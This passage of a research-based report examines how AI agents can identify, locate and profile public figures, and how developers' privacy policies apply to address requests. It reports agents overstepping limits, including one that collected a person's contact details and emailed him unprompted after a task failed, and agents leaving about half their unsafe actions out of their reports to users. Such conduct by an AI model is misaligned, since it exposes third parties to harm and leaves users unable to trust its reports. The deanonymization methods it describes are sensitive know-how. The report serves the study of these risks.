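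Wen and Li tested four of the models with and without search, and all four did better with it. Without search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named the right person in 15% to 28% of interviews, while the older GPT-4.1 Mini did so in 2.8%. Anyone can download the first three models, so a developer can't protect people just by turning off search in its own product.

The agents' main difficulty was finding the right page. They gave the right answer 91% of the time once the person's name appeared in the search results, but even the best configuration brought up the name in only 53% of interviews. An agent asked about Senator Brandt would avoid most of this difficulty, because it could search for her by name. It would still have to work out which results are current and which are about somebody else.

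### Precision and confident answers

Precision is the share of an agent's answers that are right. If an agent gives 100 names and 30 are correct, its precision is 30%, however many people it failed to find. Recall is the share of the people it searched for that it found.

Agents could suggest several names for one interview, and most suggestions were wrong. For the six strongest configurations with search, precision was between 18% and 45%. The agents also rated their confidence in each name. When Wen and Li counted only the names that these six configurations gave with high or very high confidence, precision rose to between 89% and 97%.

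A user could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking any of them. The filter also removes some correct names, and the number depends heavily on the model. Search mainly increased the number of names the agents were confident about. Kimi K3 gave confident names for about 39% of interviews with search and 12% without it, but more than 90% of those names were right in both cases.

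Some models' confidence ratings are less useful. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated "high" were correct 44% of the time, compared with 97% for those it rated "very high". Without search, DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident, and the precision of its "very high" names fell from 99% to 55%. A user who trusted those ratings would often blame the wrong person for a statement.

### What masking leaves behind

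Organizations that publish interviews usually mask the names of people, places and employers. Wen and Li tested this and other protections on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had already identified. The table gives the average share of these interviews that those configurations still identified.

| Protection | Text changed | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 0% | 75.1% |
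| Named entities masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Named entities masked and text reworded | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Passages that a trained model judged identifying removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Text unchanged, but the agent told to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% |

After masking, at least one configuration could still identify 85.3% of the interviewees. Masking software looks for names, but an ordinary phrase that combines a job, a project and a period of years can identify somebody just as well. False details protected the interviewees better, although some agents detected the contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and still named the right person.

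This matters for officials who speak anonymously about their own safety, such as the federal judge with the safe room. If an agent could identify that judge, it would reveal whose precautions were being described. A short quotation gives an agent much less information than a full interview, so the 85.3% doesn't apply directly, but masking the judge's name and court may not be enough to protect the judge's identity.

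The main result also overstates the danger to most people, because everyone in the sample had a public profile and the interviews drew on it. Wen and Li ran a similar search on 1,250 real interviews released by the AI company Anthropic. After repeated runs, they settled on 43 consistent matches (3.4%), which they couldn't confirm were correct.

Public figures have more in common with the 822 than with the 1,250, but fame doesn't always help an agent identify someone. Counting only confident answers, the configurations found an average of 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. A professor's employer and publications point to one person, whereas a large cast shares a film credit. An actor who gives an anonymous interview may be fairly safe, but the difficulty of identifying actors doesn't protect them when a user starts with their name.

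### Matching a known person to a hidden account

Agents can also connect a person's accounts on different websites. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* describes a test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the matches it made were correct. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

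A second test is closer to the situation of a public figure, because it starts with a known person. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for each owner's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. This time they used a fixed series of steps instead of an autonomous agent. One model summarized the posts, software shortlisted the 100 most similar accounts, and other models chose a match and gave it a confidence rating. At a precision of 99%, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older matching method based on lists of employers, schools and cities found 0.1%.

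A judge may discuss routes anonymously on a cycling forum. If a system links her account to her name, her posts about Saturday rides reveal part of her routine.

People who write more are easier to match. In a test on Reddit's film forums, the researchers split each user's posts into two sets and tried to match them. At a precision of 90%, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

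The Hacker News users were probably easier to identify than a cautious official would be, because they had openly linked their accounts and so had little reason to hide details about themselves. A judge who has received threats might avoid mentioning her town or her job, but she would have to be careful in every post, and posts from before her appointment may still be online.

### When nobody asks for a name

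Agents sometimes identify people during ordinary work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of ten-record datasets. One dataset in each pair was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. The researchers varied only the request. The table shows how often two of the models matched that person's records.

| Request | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
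|---|---|---|
| An ordinary question, such as whether reviewers spend more | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who appears in both tables | 85% | 92% |
| Find one particular person in the anonymous table | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 usually made the match even when the user only wanted a business analysis. The last row is closest to a request about a public figure, because the user has already chosen the target. But the agents received both tables, so they didn't have to search for anything, and real records contain far more than ten people.

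Ko and colleagues then added an instruction to protect privacy. It cut both models' matches to 7% or less under every request, but it also interfered with legitimate work. When the request concerned a particular person, Claude 4.5's task-completion score fell from 0.99 to 0.45, while GPT-5's fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. A blanket rule against combining records about a person would also stop an assistant from checking whether a council member lives in the right district.

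An agent given a harmless task can end up gathering information about a person. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and introduced faults, such as a missing file. In one run, the user asked an agent built on GPT-5 to analyze a data file on somebody's website. When the agent couldn't open the file, it collected the site owner's email address and links to the owner's personal profiles, and it emailed the owner, unprompted, to ask for the data. The email tool was simulated, so nobody received the message. The agent then kept searching the owner's other pages but never found the file.

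Jha and colleagues call this "autonomous doxxing". It was milder than most doxxing, because the agent collected contact details rather than a home address and didn't publish them. It was also uncommon. In 912 runs with GPT-5 in which something went wrong, the researchers counted 20 serious cases in which an agent disclosed other people's details when the task didn't call for it, and 192 in which an agent contacted somebody without permission or prepared to. Across all the models, agents left about half of their unsafe actions out of their reports to the user.

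A similar failure could affect an official. Suppose a constituent asks an agent to send Senator Brandt an invitation, and the contact form on her office's website is broken. A persistent agent might look for another way to reach her and find her home address. A filter that checks only the user's request wouldn't catch this, because the user asked for nothing improper. The developer would need to limit what the agent may look for when a task fails, or have it stop and report the broken form.

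### Finding where a photograph was taken

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested whether 13 AI models could work out where 500 photographs were taken, including selfies and pictures of private homes. The researchers took the photographs in California and staged many of them to resemble social media posts. They compared the models with 268 people with no particular skill at the task.

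| Who guessed | Photographs with a usable answer | Median error | Within 564 meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.35 km | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.63 km | 20% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81% | 5.46 km | 15% |
| Non-expert people | 99% | 37.22 km | 6% |

California's privacy law treats a location as precise if it is accurate to within 564 meters (1,850 feet). A circle of that radius covers one square kilometer, which in a suburb can contain hundreds of homes. An error of 4.35 kilometers leaves about 59 square kilometers to search. For most photographs, the models found the area but not the house, and they did worse on private homes than on pictures of people elsewhere. Some median errors are also misleading. GPT-4o's median error was only 0.40 kilometers, but it gave a usable answer for just 13% of the photographs, presumably the easier ones.

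The photographs came without names, but someone looking for a public figure usually knows the city already and may have several possible addresses from a people-search site. They then only need a photograph of the front porch to tell which address is right, so a photograph too vague to locate on its own could still be dangerous. The error distances don't measure this easier task.

*GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on photographs from 108 countries, excluding those dominated by a famous landmark. The model named the right city for 51.3% of the photographs. The paper also presents a system that looks for revealing details, such as a small street sign, and alters them before the user posts the picture. This cut Gemini's success rate to 13.8%. At its strictest setting, the system took a median of 8.3 minutes and cost a median of 32 cents per photograph. A politician's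 staff could use it for official posts, but it wouldn't help with photographs taken by fans or neighbors.

An assistant can also give a less exact answer. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, argue that giving an exact location may be fine for a picture of a landmark but not for one of a private house. Four small open models gave more detail than human reviewers thought appropriate in 23% to 44% of their usable answers. The reviewers' standard depends on what the picture shows, but naming a landmark gives away a singer's live location if a fan has just photographed her in front of it.

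### Refusing after the search

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. In the accompanying system card, a document about the product's risks and safety tests, OpenAI warned that the agent could compile personal information scattered across many websites. OpenAI said it trained its models to refuse requests for private information, such as a private person's home address, even when the information is online. That example leaves unclear whether the agent should also refuse to give the home address of a public figure, such as a senator.

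A developer can test such training by counting how often the agent refuses, but this measures only what the agent wrote at the end. In Wen and Li's experiment, agents given a privacy instruction withheld the name in 989 of 1,716 attempts. In 37% of those cases, the right name had already appeared in their search results. In 58%, the agent still described the person, sometimes in enough detail for a reader to find the name with one more search.

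After receiving the instruction, two configurations identified nobody correctly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview still retrieved the person's name in 62% of interviews, and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting did so in 18%. The two would look equally safe in a test that checked only final answers. Some models barely changed their behavior. For example, GPT-5 Mini at its lowest reasoning setting identified 61.5% of the interviewees without the instruction and 58.0% with it.

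An agent might refuse to give Brandt's home address but still reveal it to a user who can see its work, for example by listing the pages it visited, including the one that shows the address. It might also save its notes to a file or pass them to another agent. Developers should therefore test what the agent searches for and stores as well as its final answer. Stopping the search early would be safer than hiding its result.

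### Finding a named person's current home

None of these experiments measures how often an agent can find and verify a named official's current home or daily routine. The closest tests are *Profiling for Pennies*, which scored whole profiles, and Futurism's chatbot test, which covered private people.

Results for anonymous people may understate or overstate how well an agent can find an official's home. They may understate it because the user supplies the official's name, so the agent can skip its hardest step. They may overstate it because a current home address is unusually hard to establish. A professor's old paper is still evidence of who wrote it, but an old listing may show a house that the professor sold years ago. An official may also own a house through a company, rent a second one near the capital, or have had the correct listing removed.

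For home addresses, the agents' confidence ratings may matter most. If agents could rate their confidence in addresses as accurately as the best of them did for names, a user could discard most of the outdated and mistaken addresses that Grok mixed in with correct ones. This would protect people living at the wrong addresses, but not the targets.

This skill may not carry over. Several people-search sites may copy the same outdated record, so an agent could find five sources that agree but are all wrong. The sources in the anonymous interviews were more varied, and a wrong candidate was more likely to contradict one of them.

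Researchers could test these agents by recruiting volunteers who know the right answers, including former officials and people who have had their listings removed. They would need to record separately whether the agent found the right person, whether that person still lives at the address, and whether any routine it reported was true. They would also need to repeat each search, because Wen and Li found that the same interview could produce different candidates on different runs. The results would have to stay private, since a stalker could use any accurate profile. For a similar reason, Wen and Li don't release their interviews or the interviewees' names.

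## Developers' written rules, applied to sample requests

An agent that can find a senator's house may give the address to anyone who asks, unless its developer has trained or instructed it not to. Several developers publish relevant rules. OpenAI's rules cover how its models should answer, while most of the others cover what users may do with a model, and those protect the senator less.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

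The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to give out private or sensitive details about people, even details that anyone could find on the web. The rule is looser for public figures, and a model should be able to give information about them that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure".

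A candidate's home address on a campaign page is generally public, but giving it to an angry stranger could still cause harm. OpenAI therefore doesn't treat a fact as safe to repeat just because it is already public.

In one of the privacy rule's three examples, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a mistake. When the user then asks for the mayor's personal cell phone number, the model should decline, and can offer the office details or help the user make contact through official channels.

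In another example, a user asks for a list of real estate agents in Plano, Texas. The model should provide the list, including contact details, because the agents want customers to find them. OpenAI evidently does not object to lists in themselves.

The third example is the closest to a request for home addresses. A user wants to approach the employees of a company called Acme about a partnership, and asks for everyone's email, home address, phone number, Social Security number and credit card details. The model should withhold the private details but suggest a better way to start the conversation. It would be a mistake for the model to simply refuse, or to plan to look up the employees' homes on Chicago's property map. Cities publish such maps for anyone to use, so OpenAI seems to treat an ordinary employee's home address as private even when a government has published it.

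None of the three examples involves a public figure's home or travel. The example about the mayor's cell phone suggests that a model should also withhold a senator's private address, but the comparison is imperfect because property deeds, unlike personal phone numbers, are usually public. OpenAI could resolve this by adding a short example about the street where a judge lives.

OpenAI places the privacy rule at the "root" level, the highest of five levels of authority. Neither users nor businesses that build assistants on OpenAI's model can switch off a root rule. If the model followed the Spec, a people-search site couldn't simply instruct it to read out addresses.

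The rule has one large exception, for material the user has supplied. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and the model turns it into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that rearranging the material adds little risk because the user already has it. The model may not fill in missing details or fetch more from a link.

This exception works less well for a list of homes. The blogger Publius could have pasted in his 40 legislators' addresses and received a table that any spreadsheet program could also produce. If he had asked for the shortest driving route past all 40 houses, the model would still have used only the material he supplied, but the route would have been much more useful to an attacker than the table. OpenAI forbids "refining dangerous details" in supplied material, which ought to rule out the route.

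### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version groups the rules under five values, drops most of the advice on style, and calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had kept its red lines, but that its explanation of root-level rules now puts less emphasis on physical harm and more on "exposing private personal information" and breaking the law. He thinks the change is bad. For home addresses, privacy and physical safety are hard to separate, because officials mostly want their addresses kept private so that nobody comes to hurt them.

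The rule about other people's private information has probably stayed much the same. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's announcements, does not mention a change to the rule in its note on the October revision. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) does not mention one in its note on the earlier August 18 revision either. Both notes mention smaller adjustments without listing them all, so the wording may have changed slightly.

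The October version adds a section on how a model should use what it remembers about a user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two of its examples. When ChatGPT writes to a user's colleagues about changing restaurants, it should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy the user confided. When it writes a birthday invitation for a friend who has recently stopped drinking, it should suggest ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety.

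The same principle would help a senator whose aide has pasted her travel plans into a chat. If the aide later asks for a message to a caterer, the model should include the delivery time and leave out the senator's hotel.

Mowshowitz also noticed a new instruction that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that is not allowed to look up a judge's home address therefore cannot have a second agent do it.

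CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the new text. They didn't fully follow the earlier rule from October 2025 either. About half a year after OpenAI published it, ChatGPT gave Matt Novak one of his former home addresses.

OpenAI also tries to limit the personal data its models learn. According to its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company does not train on sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data, which presumably include people-search sites. A model with web search can still read those sites while answering, so OpenAI relies on refusals in those cases. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes models trained to decline requests for "certain" private information even if it is publicly available, but does not specify which information.

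### Anthropic's rules for users and for Claude

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, last updated on November 12, 2026, sets rules for the people and businesses that use Claude, not for what Claude writes. Anthropic monitors use of its products and can warn, limit or suspend someone who breaks the policy. The policy doesn't mention home addresses, but four of its prohibitions could apply to someone trying to find a public figure.

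| What users may not do | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Collect or seek private information, such as non-public contact details | When they lack permission |
| Build profiles from several sources to sell or pass on | When the person hasn't agreed and the profile furthers another banned use |
| Compile a dossier, or locate someone from anonymous activity | When the aim is to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm |
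| Track a person or their property by monitoring location or movements | When the person hasn't consented |

A user who only asks where a judge lives may not break any of these rules. If the address is in a public deed, it may not count as a non-public contact detail. The bans on profiles and dossiers depend on the user's intent, which Anthropic often can't know. Vance Boelter would have broken the rule on dossiers with his first search, but that wouldn't have been clear from the search alone.

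The rule on tracking is much broader, because it doesn't require a bad purpose. It covers property, including private jets, and analysis of data that somebody has already collected. Read literally, it forbids a climate campaigner from using Claude to list the flights a chief executive took last year.

Anthropic makes exceptions for journalism and for aggregated analysis, so adding up the jet's emissions is probably allowed. But the exceptions don't apply to activities used for "the purposes prohibited above", which include tracking someone without consent. A reporter following a minister's plane can't be sure whether the exception or the prohibition applies.

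Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) kept the company's earlier restrictions on surveillance, tracking and profiling. The current policy also bans coordinating malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection, which could apply to someone who uses multiple accounts to compile a list of home addresses one name at a time.

Anthropic also makes users responsible for what their agents do. If a senator's contact form is broken and a constituent's agent finds her home address instead, the constituent would be responsible for a search they never requested, although the developer is in a better position to prevent it.

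Anthropic sets out its instructions for Claude in a constitution, which it published in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh, but it has no fixed rule about home addresses. Claude may therefore handle an unusual case more sensibly than it would under a fixed rule, but a judge can't tell from the constitution whether Claude will protect her address.

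### xAI, Google and Meta

The policies that xAI, Google and Meta had in force in 2025 also mostly set rules for users. xAI prohibited using Grok to violate a person's privacy. Google prohibited using its generative AI to track or monitor people without their consent, or to use personal data without legally required consent. It reserved the right to make exceptions, for example where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm. Meta prohibited using its downloadable Llama 4 models to collect or disclose private information about people without a legal right to do so.

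| Rules | Who must follow them | Home addresses | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model | Withheld for ordinary employees, no example for public figures | No example |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Users | Covered only by wider rules on private information | No tracking without consent |
| Anthropic's constitution | The model | Left to judgment | Left to judgment |
| xAI's terms | Users | Covered only by a general ban on violating privacy | Same general ban |
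| Google's policy | Users | Covered only by a rule on personal data | No tracking without consent |
| Meta's Llama 4 policy | Users | Covered only by a rule on private information | No specific rule |

A rule for users gives a company grounds to close an account after misuse, but it doesn't stop a model from answering. Futurism found that Grok gave out ten people's current home addresses despite xAI's terms. Meta's rule is the hardest to enforce, because people can run a downloaded model on their own computers, where Meta can't see what they ask.

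### One answer for everyone who sends the same message

An assistant usually can't tell whether a particular user is a stalker, but it can make a rough guess about who sends a certain kind of message. Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same setting, and choose the answer that would be best overall if they all received it.

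Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant which street a judge lives on. Most are curious or want to send a letter, a few are reporters or process servers, and one wants to hurt the judge. An assistant that gives the reporters the street also gives it to the attacker. If they all ask for the courthouse's address instead, the answer hardly helps the attacker.

Under the constitution, Claude should refuse some requests even if only one asker in a million would misuse the answer, because the harm would be so great. It can answer others even if most askers mean harm, because the answer would do little damage. A singer's tour dates are close to the second extreme. Even if half the people asking were obsessed fans, Claude would add little risk by repeating dates that are already advertised on posters.

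The setting and the earlier messages change who is likely to be asking. People who ask for a judge's street after three furious messages about a custody ruling are a smaller and more dangerous group than people who ask with no earlier messages. Those who ask through a title insurer's software are a safer group, since insurers need to know who owns a house.

The method only works if the assistant is consistent. Suppose an assistant refuses to give an address nine times out of ten, and each reply is independent. Someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting the address at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An honest user who asks once will probably be refused, so occasional leniency mostly helps people who keep asking.

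The method can seem unfair to honest users, because a process server may be refused because of someone else's intentions. A clerk could check her identification, but a chatbot normally can't. The assistant can make the refusal less of a setback by giving her something else she can use.

### A break-even calculation

A simple formula can make these judgments explicit. Giving the full answer does more good than harm when:

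(1 − p) × b > p × u × h

Here, p is the share of askers who mean harm, and u is how much the answer raises the chance that one of them causes harm. The severity of that harm is h, and b is how much more the full answer is worth to an honest user than the safer answer the assistant could have given.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 1 asker in 10,000 means harm, that an answer raises a malicious asker's chance of carrying out an attack by one percentage point, and that an attack does $10 million of harm. Out of a million askers, 100 mean harm, and the answers lead to one extra attack. The other 999,900 askers would each have to gain slightly more than $10 to offset that harm.

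Someone who wants to write to a judge gains almost nothing from the judge's home address if the assistant offers the courthouse address instead. With these numbers, the assistant should withhold the home address. In the next table, only the added risk changes.

| Added risk (invented) | Benefit needed per honest request |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $100 |
| 1 in 100 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 cents |
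| 1 in 1,000,000 | A tenth of a cent |

The top row might describe a request for the address of a judge who has had every listing of it removed, and the bottom row a request for the address of the White House. The same people could be asking in both cases, and an attack could be equally terrible, but the added risk is 100,000 times higher for the judge.

When p is small, a tenfold error in p, u or h has the same effect on the benefit needed, but h is the easiest to estimate. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at about $13 million when assessing safety rules, so $10 million is a reasonable figure for one killing. That figure leaves out the family's fear and any effect on a judge's rulings.

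Guesses about p and u could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. A developer could learn something about p by studying what people who ask for addresses say later in the conversation. For u, even a controlled comparison of chatbots with search engines would measure only how much easier the address was to find, not how many more attacks followed. Because u also varies most between requests, it will often determine the result.

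The benefit, b, is an average over all honest askers. Suppose 1 in 50 needs the home address for something worth $100, while the others would do equally well with an office address. The average benefit is then $2. With p and h as before, giving the home address is worthwhile only if the added risk is below about 1 in 500.

Sharing a list of home addresses takes a much larger benefit to justify. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 people who ask for a whole committee's home addresses intends harm, and that the list raises that person's chance of carrying out an attack by 1 in 20. Each honest asker would then have to gain about $500 from the list, even if the attacker reached only one house. Few people would gain that much from it.

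One objection to the formula is that it adds up gains and losses for different people. The judge bears nearly all the risk and gets almost none of the benefit, and she might reasonably deny that a million small conveniences could justify that risk. A developer who agrees with her could give the harm several times as much weight. The formula can also undervalue journalism if b includes only what the reporter gains, because a story about a corrupt official also benefits its readers.

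### Claims that an assistant can't check

An assistant might help honest users by giving an address only to those who state a good reason. Suppose it gives the judge's address to anyone who claims to be a process server. Among the million askers in the first example, 2,000 are process servers and 100 mean harm. If half of those 100 learn to make the same claim, 50 of the 2,050 people making it are dangerous, or 1 in 41.

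With the same added risk and harm as before, those 50 people would cause half an attack on average, or $5 million of harm. Each of the 2,000 process servers would have to gain $2,500 from the answer to justify it, compared with about $10 when nobody had to give a reason. The rule makes the answer harder to justify because it excludes most of the harmless askers but only half of the dangerous ones.

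OpenAI makes a similar point in its rules on political persuasion. If a model tailored its arguments to users who described themselves, anyone could get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI also allows no "good cause" exception for restricted material such as private information, even for legitimate research.

Asking users why they want an address wouldn't help much, because dishonest users would soon learn which answer works. In a rule about illegal activity, OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

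People have little reason to falsely claim that they want to frighten a judge, so an assistant should take such a statement seriously. OpenAI's models are supposed to refuse to help a user who reveals an illegal purpose, even if they would give the same information to someone else.

A stated purpose can also help an assistant decide what to offer instead of an address. A user who says they have to serve papers on a judge needs to know the rules for serving them and how to hire a process server. A user who wants to complain about the judge's behavior needs to know which body handles complaints. Neither answer reveals anything dangerous if the user is lying.

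A developer could also check claims outside the conversation. Anthropic runs programs in which cybersecurity and life-sciences users can apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar program could verify process servers, reporters and security companies. It would make lying harder, but someone would have to decide who qualifies. The editor of a small local site, such as Charles Kratovil, might have trouble qualifying where a national newspaper would not. The developer would also have to watch for stolen or misused accounts.

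### Eight sample requests

The table gives a reasonable answer to each of eight requests, assuming that nothing earlier in the conversation suggests a threat.

| Request | Answer | Useful alternative or addition |
|---|---|---|
| A senator's office address | Give it | The office's phone number and contact form |
| A president's official residence | Give it | How to visit or send mail |
| The street where a judge lives | Decline | The courthouse's address and how to make a complaint |
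| The town where a mayor lives | Usually give it | The source, its date and the residency rule |
| The home addresses of a state's legislators | Decline | A table of office addresses and votes |
| Where a chief executive is flying today | Decline | Announced events, or totals for past flights |
| A singer's tour dates | Give them | The official ticket page |
| Everything online that shows where a security team's client lives | Decline in an ordinary chat | A general guide to removing listings |

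The developers' rules don't prevent an assistant from giving out the senator's office details or the singer's tour dates. In OpenAI's Toronto example, refusing to give office details is a mistake. Repeating tour dates that a promoter has announced isn't tracking in any ordinary sense, so Anthropic's ban shouldn't apply. A follow-up question about the singer's hotel needs a different answer.

An assistant that reacts to the words "home address" might wrongly refuse to name an official residence. The White House is public and guarded, so naming it adds practically no risk. Some governors have an official mansion but live in a private house. If a user asks where such a governor lives, the assistant can identify the mansion as the official residence without claiming that the governor lives there.

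Developers' rules differ more over the judge's street. OpenAI's rule points toward refusal, even if a deed or a people-search site shows the street. Anthropic's usage policy doesn't clearly forbid a curious user from asking, so the result depends on Claude's judgment. xAI's general ban on violating privacy doesn't clearly settle the question either. Whatever the rule, the assistant should also decline to confirm or rule out a user's guess at the street.

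None of these policies distinguishes a town from a street address. A model that applied OpenAI's ban on private information too broadly might refuse to say whether the mayor lives in the city, which voters may need to know. Naming the town is usually enough, as it would have been in Kratovil's case. An assistant should be more careful if the town is tiny or the mayor faces active threats.

OpenAI's Acme example suggests that a model should refuse to compile the legislators' home addresses. The refusal should be easier to justify for people who receive death threats than for Acme's employees. A user breaks Anthropic's rule on dossiers only if they intend to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone. Claude should refuse without waiting for proof of that intent, because a committee's office addresses serve nearly every honest purpose.

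The developers' rules differ most on the request about the chief executive's flight. Anthropic forbids users to track a person's property without consent, and Google's policy was similar. OpenAI gives no example about travel, and its general test is hard to apply because a jet's position is usually public but could help someone intercept the passenger. X, which belongs to the same company as Grok, no longer mentions live locations in its written policy. An assistant can avoid most of the danger by discussing the trip only after the jet has left its destination.

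The security team's request is the hardest of the eight, because a good answer could save the team hours but would be just as useful to a stalker. Anthropic exempts tracking that the person has agreed to, so a team with its client's permission probably isn't breaking the usage policy, but Claude can't verify that permission. OpenAI's privacy rule has no exception for consent, apart from the one for material that the user supplies.

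Even if the assistant left out the address and reported only that three particular sites showed the client's current home, a stalker would know exactly where to look. A general guide to removing listings is safer because everyone gets the same one. It has to name the sites that sell addresses, but those are easy to find, so the added risk is small.

A developer could offer the full search as a separate service that verifies the client's identity and consent, then sends the results to the client instead of to whoever made the request. Anthropic can also agree on different limits with government customers, so an agency that guards officials might get access that a private bodyguard wouldn't.

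### What a refusal costs reporters

Reporters sometimes need an official's address to do their work, and if an AI assistant flatly refuses to provide it, they have to get it another way. That takes little effort for a large newsroom that already pays for a commercial records database, but the editor of a one-person site may have to write to a county office and wait.

Anthropic makes an exception for journalism in its rules on surveillance and tracking, but not in its separate rules on private information. OpenAI makes no exception for journalism, but its models may work with documents the reporter provides, such as a deed.

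This becomes riskier when the document is large. A reporter investigating a vote on rent control might upload a county's property records with a list of 40 legislators and ask which of them own rental housing. The model would only be sorting the reporter's own files, which OpenAI's exception seems to allow, but a complete answer could include most of the legislators' home addresses.

A spreadsheet program could match the names too, so the added risk is fairly small. The assistant can reduce it further by listing which legislators own rental property and how many buildings each has, without the street addresses. The reporter can still check every result, because the addresses are in the uploaded file.
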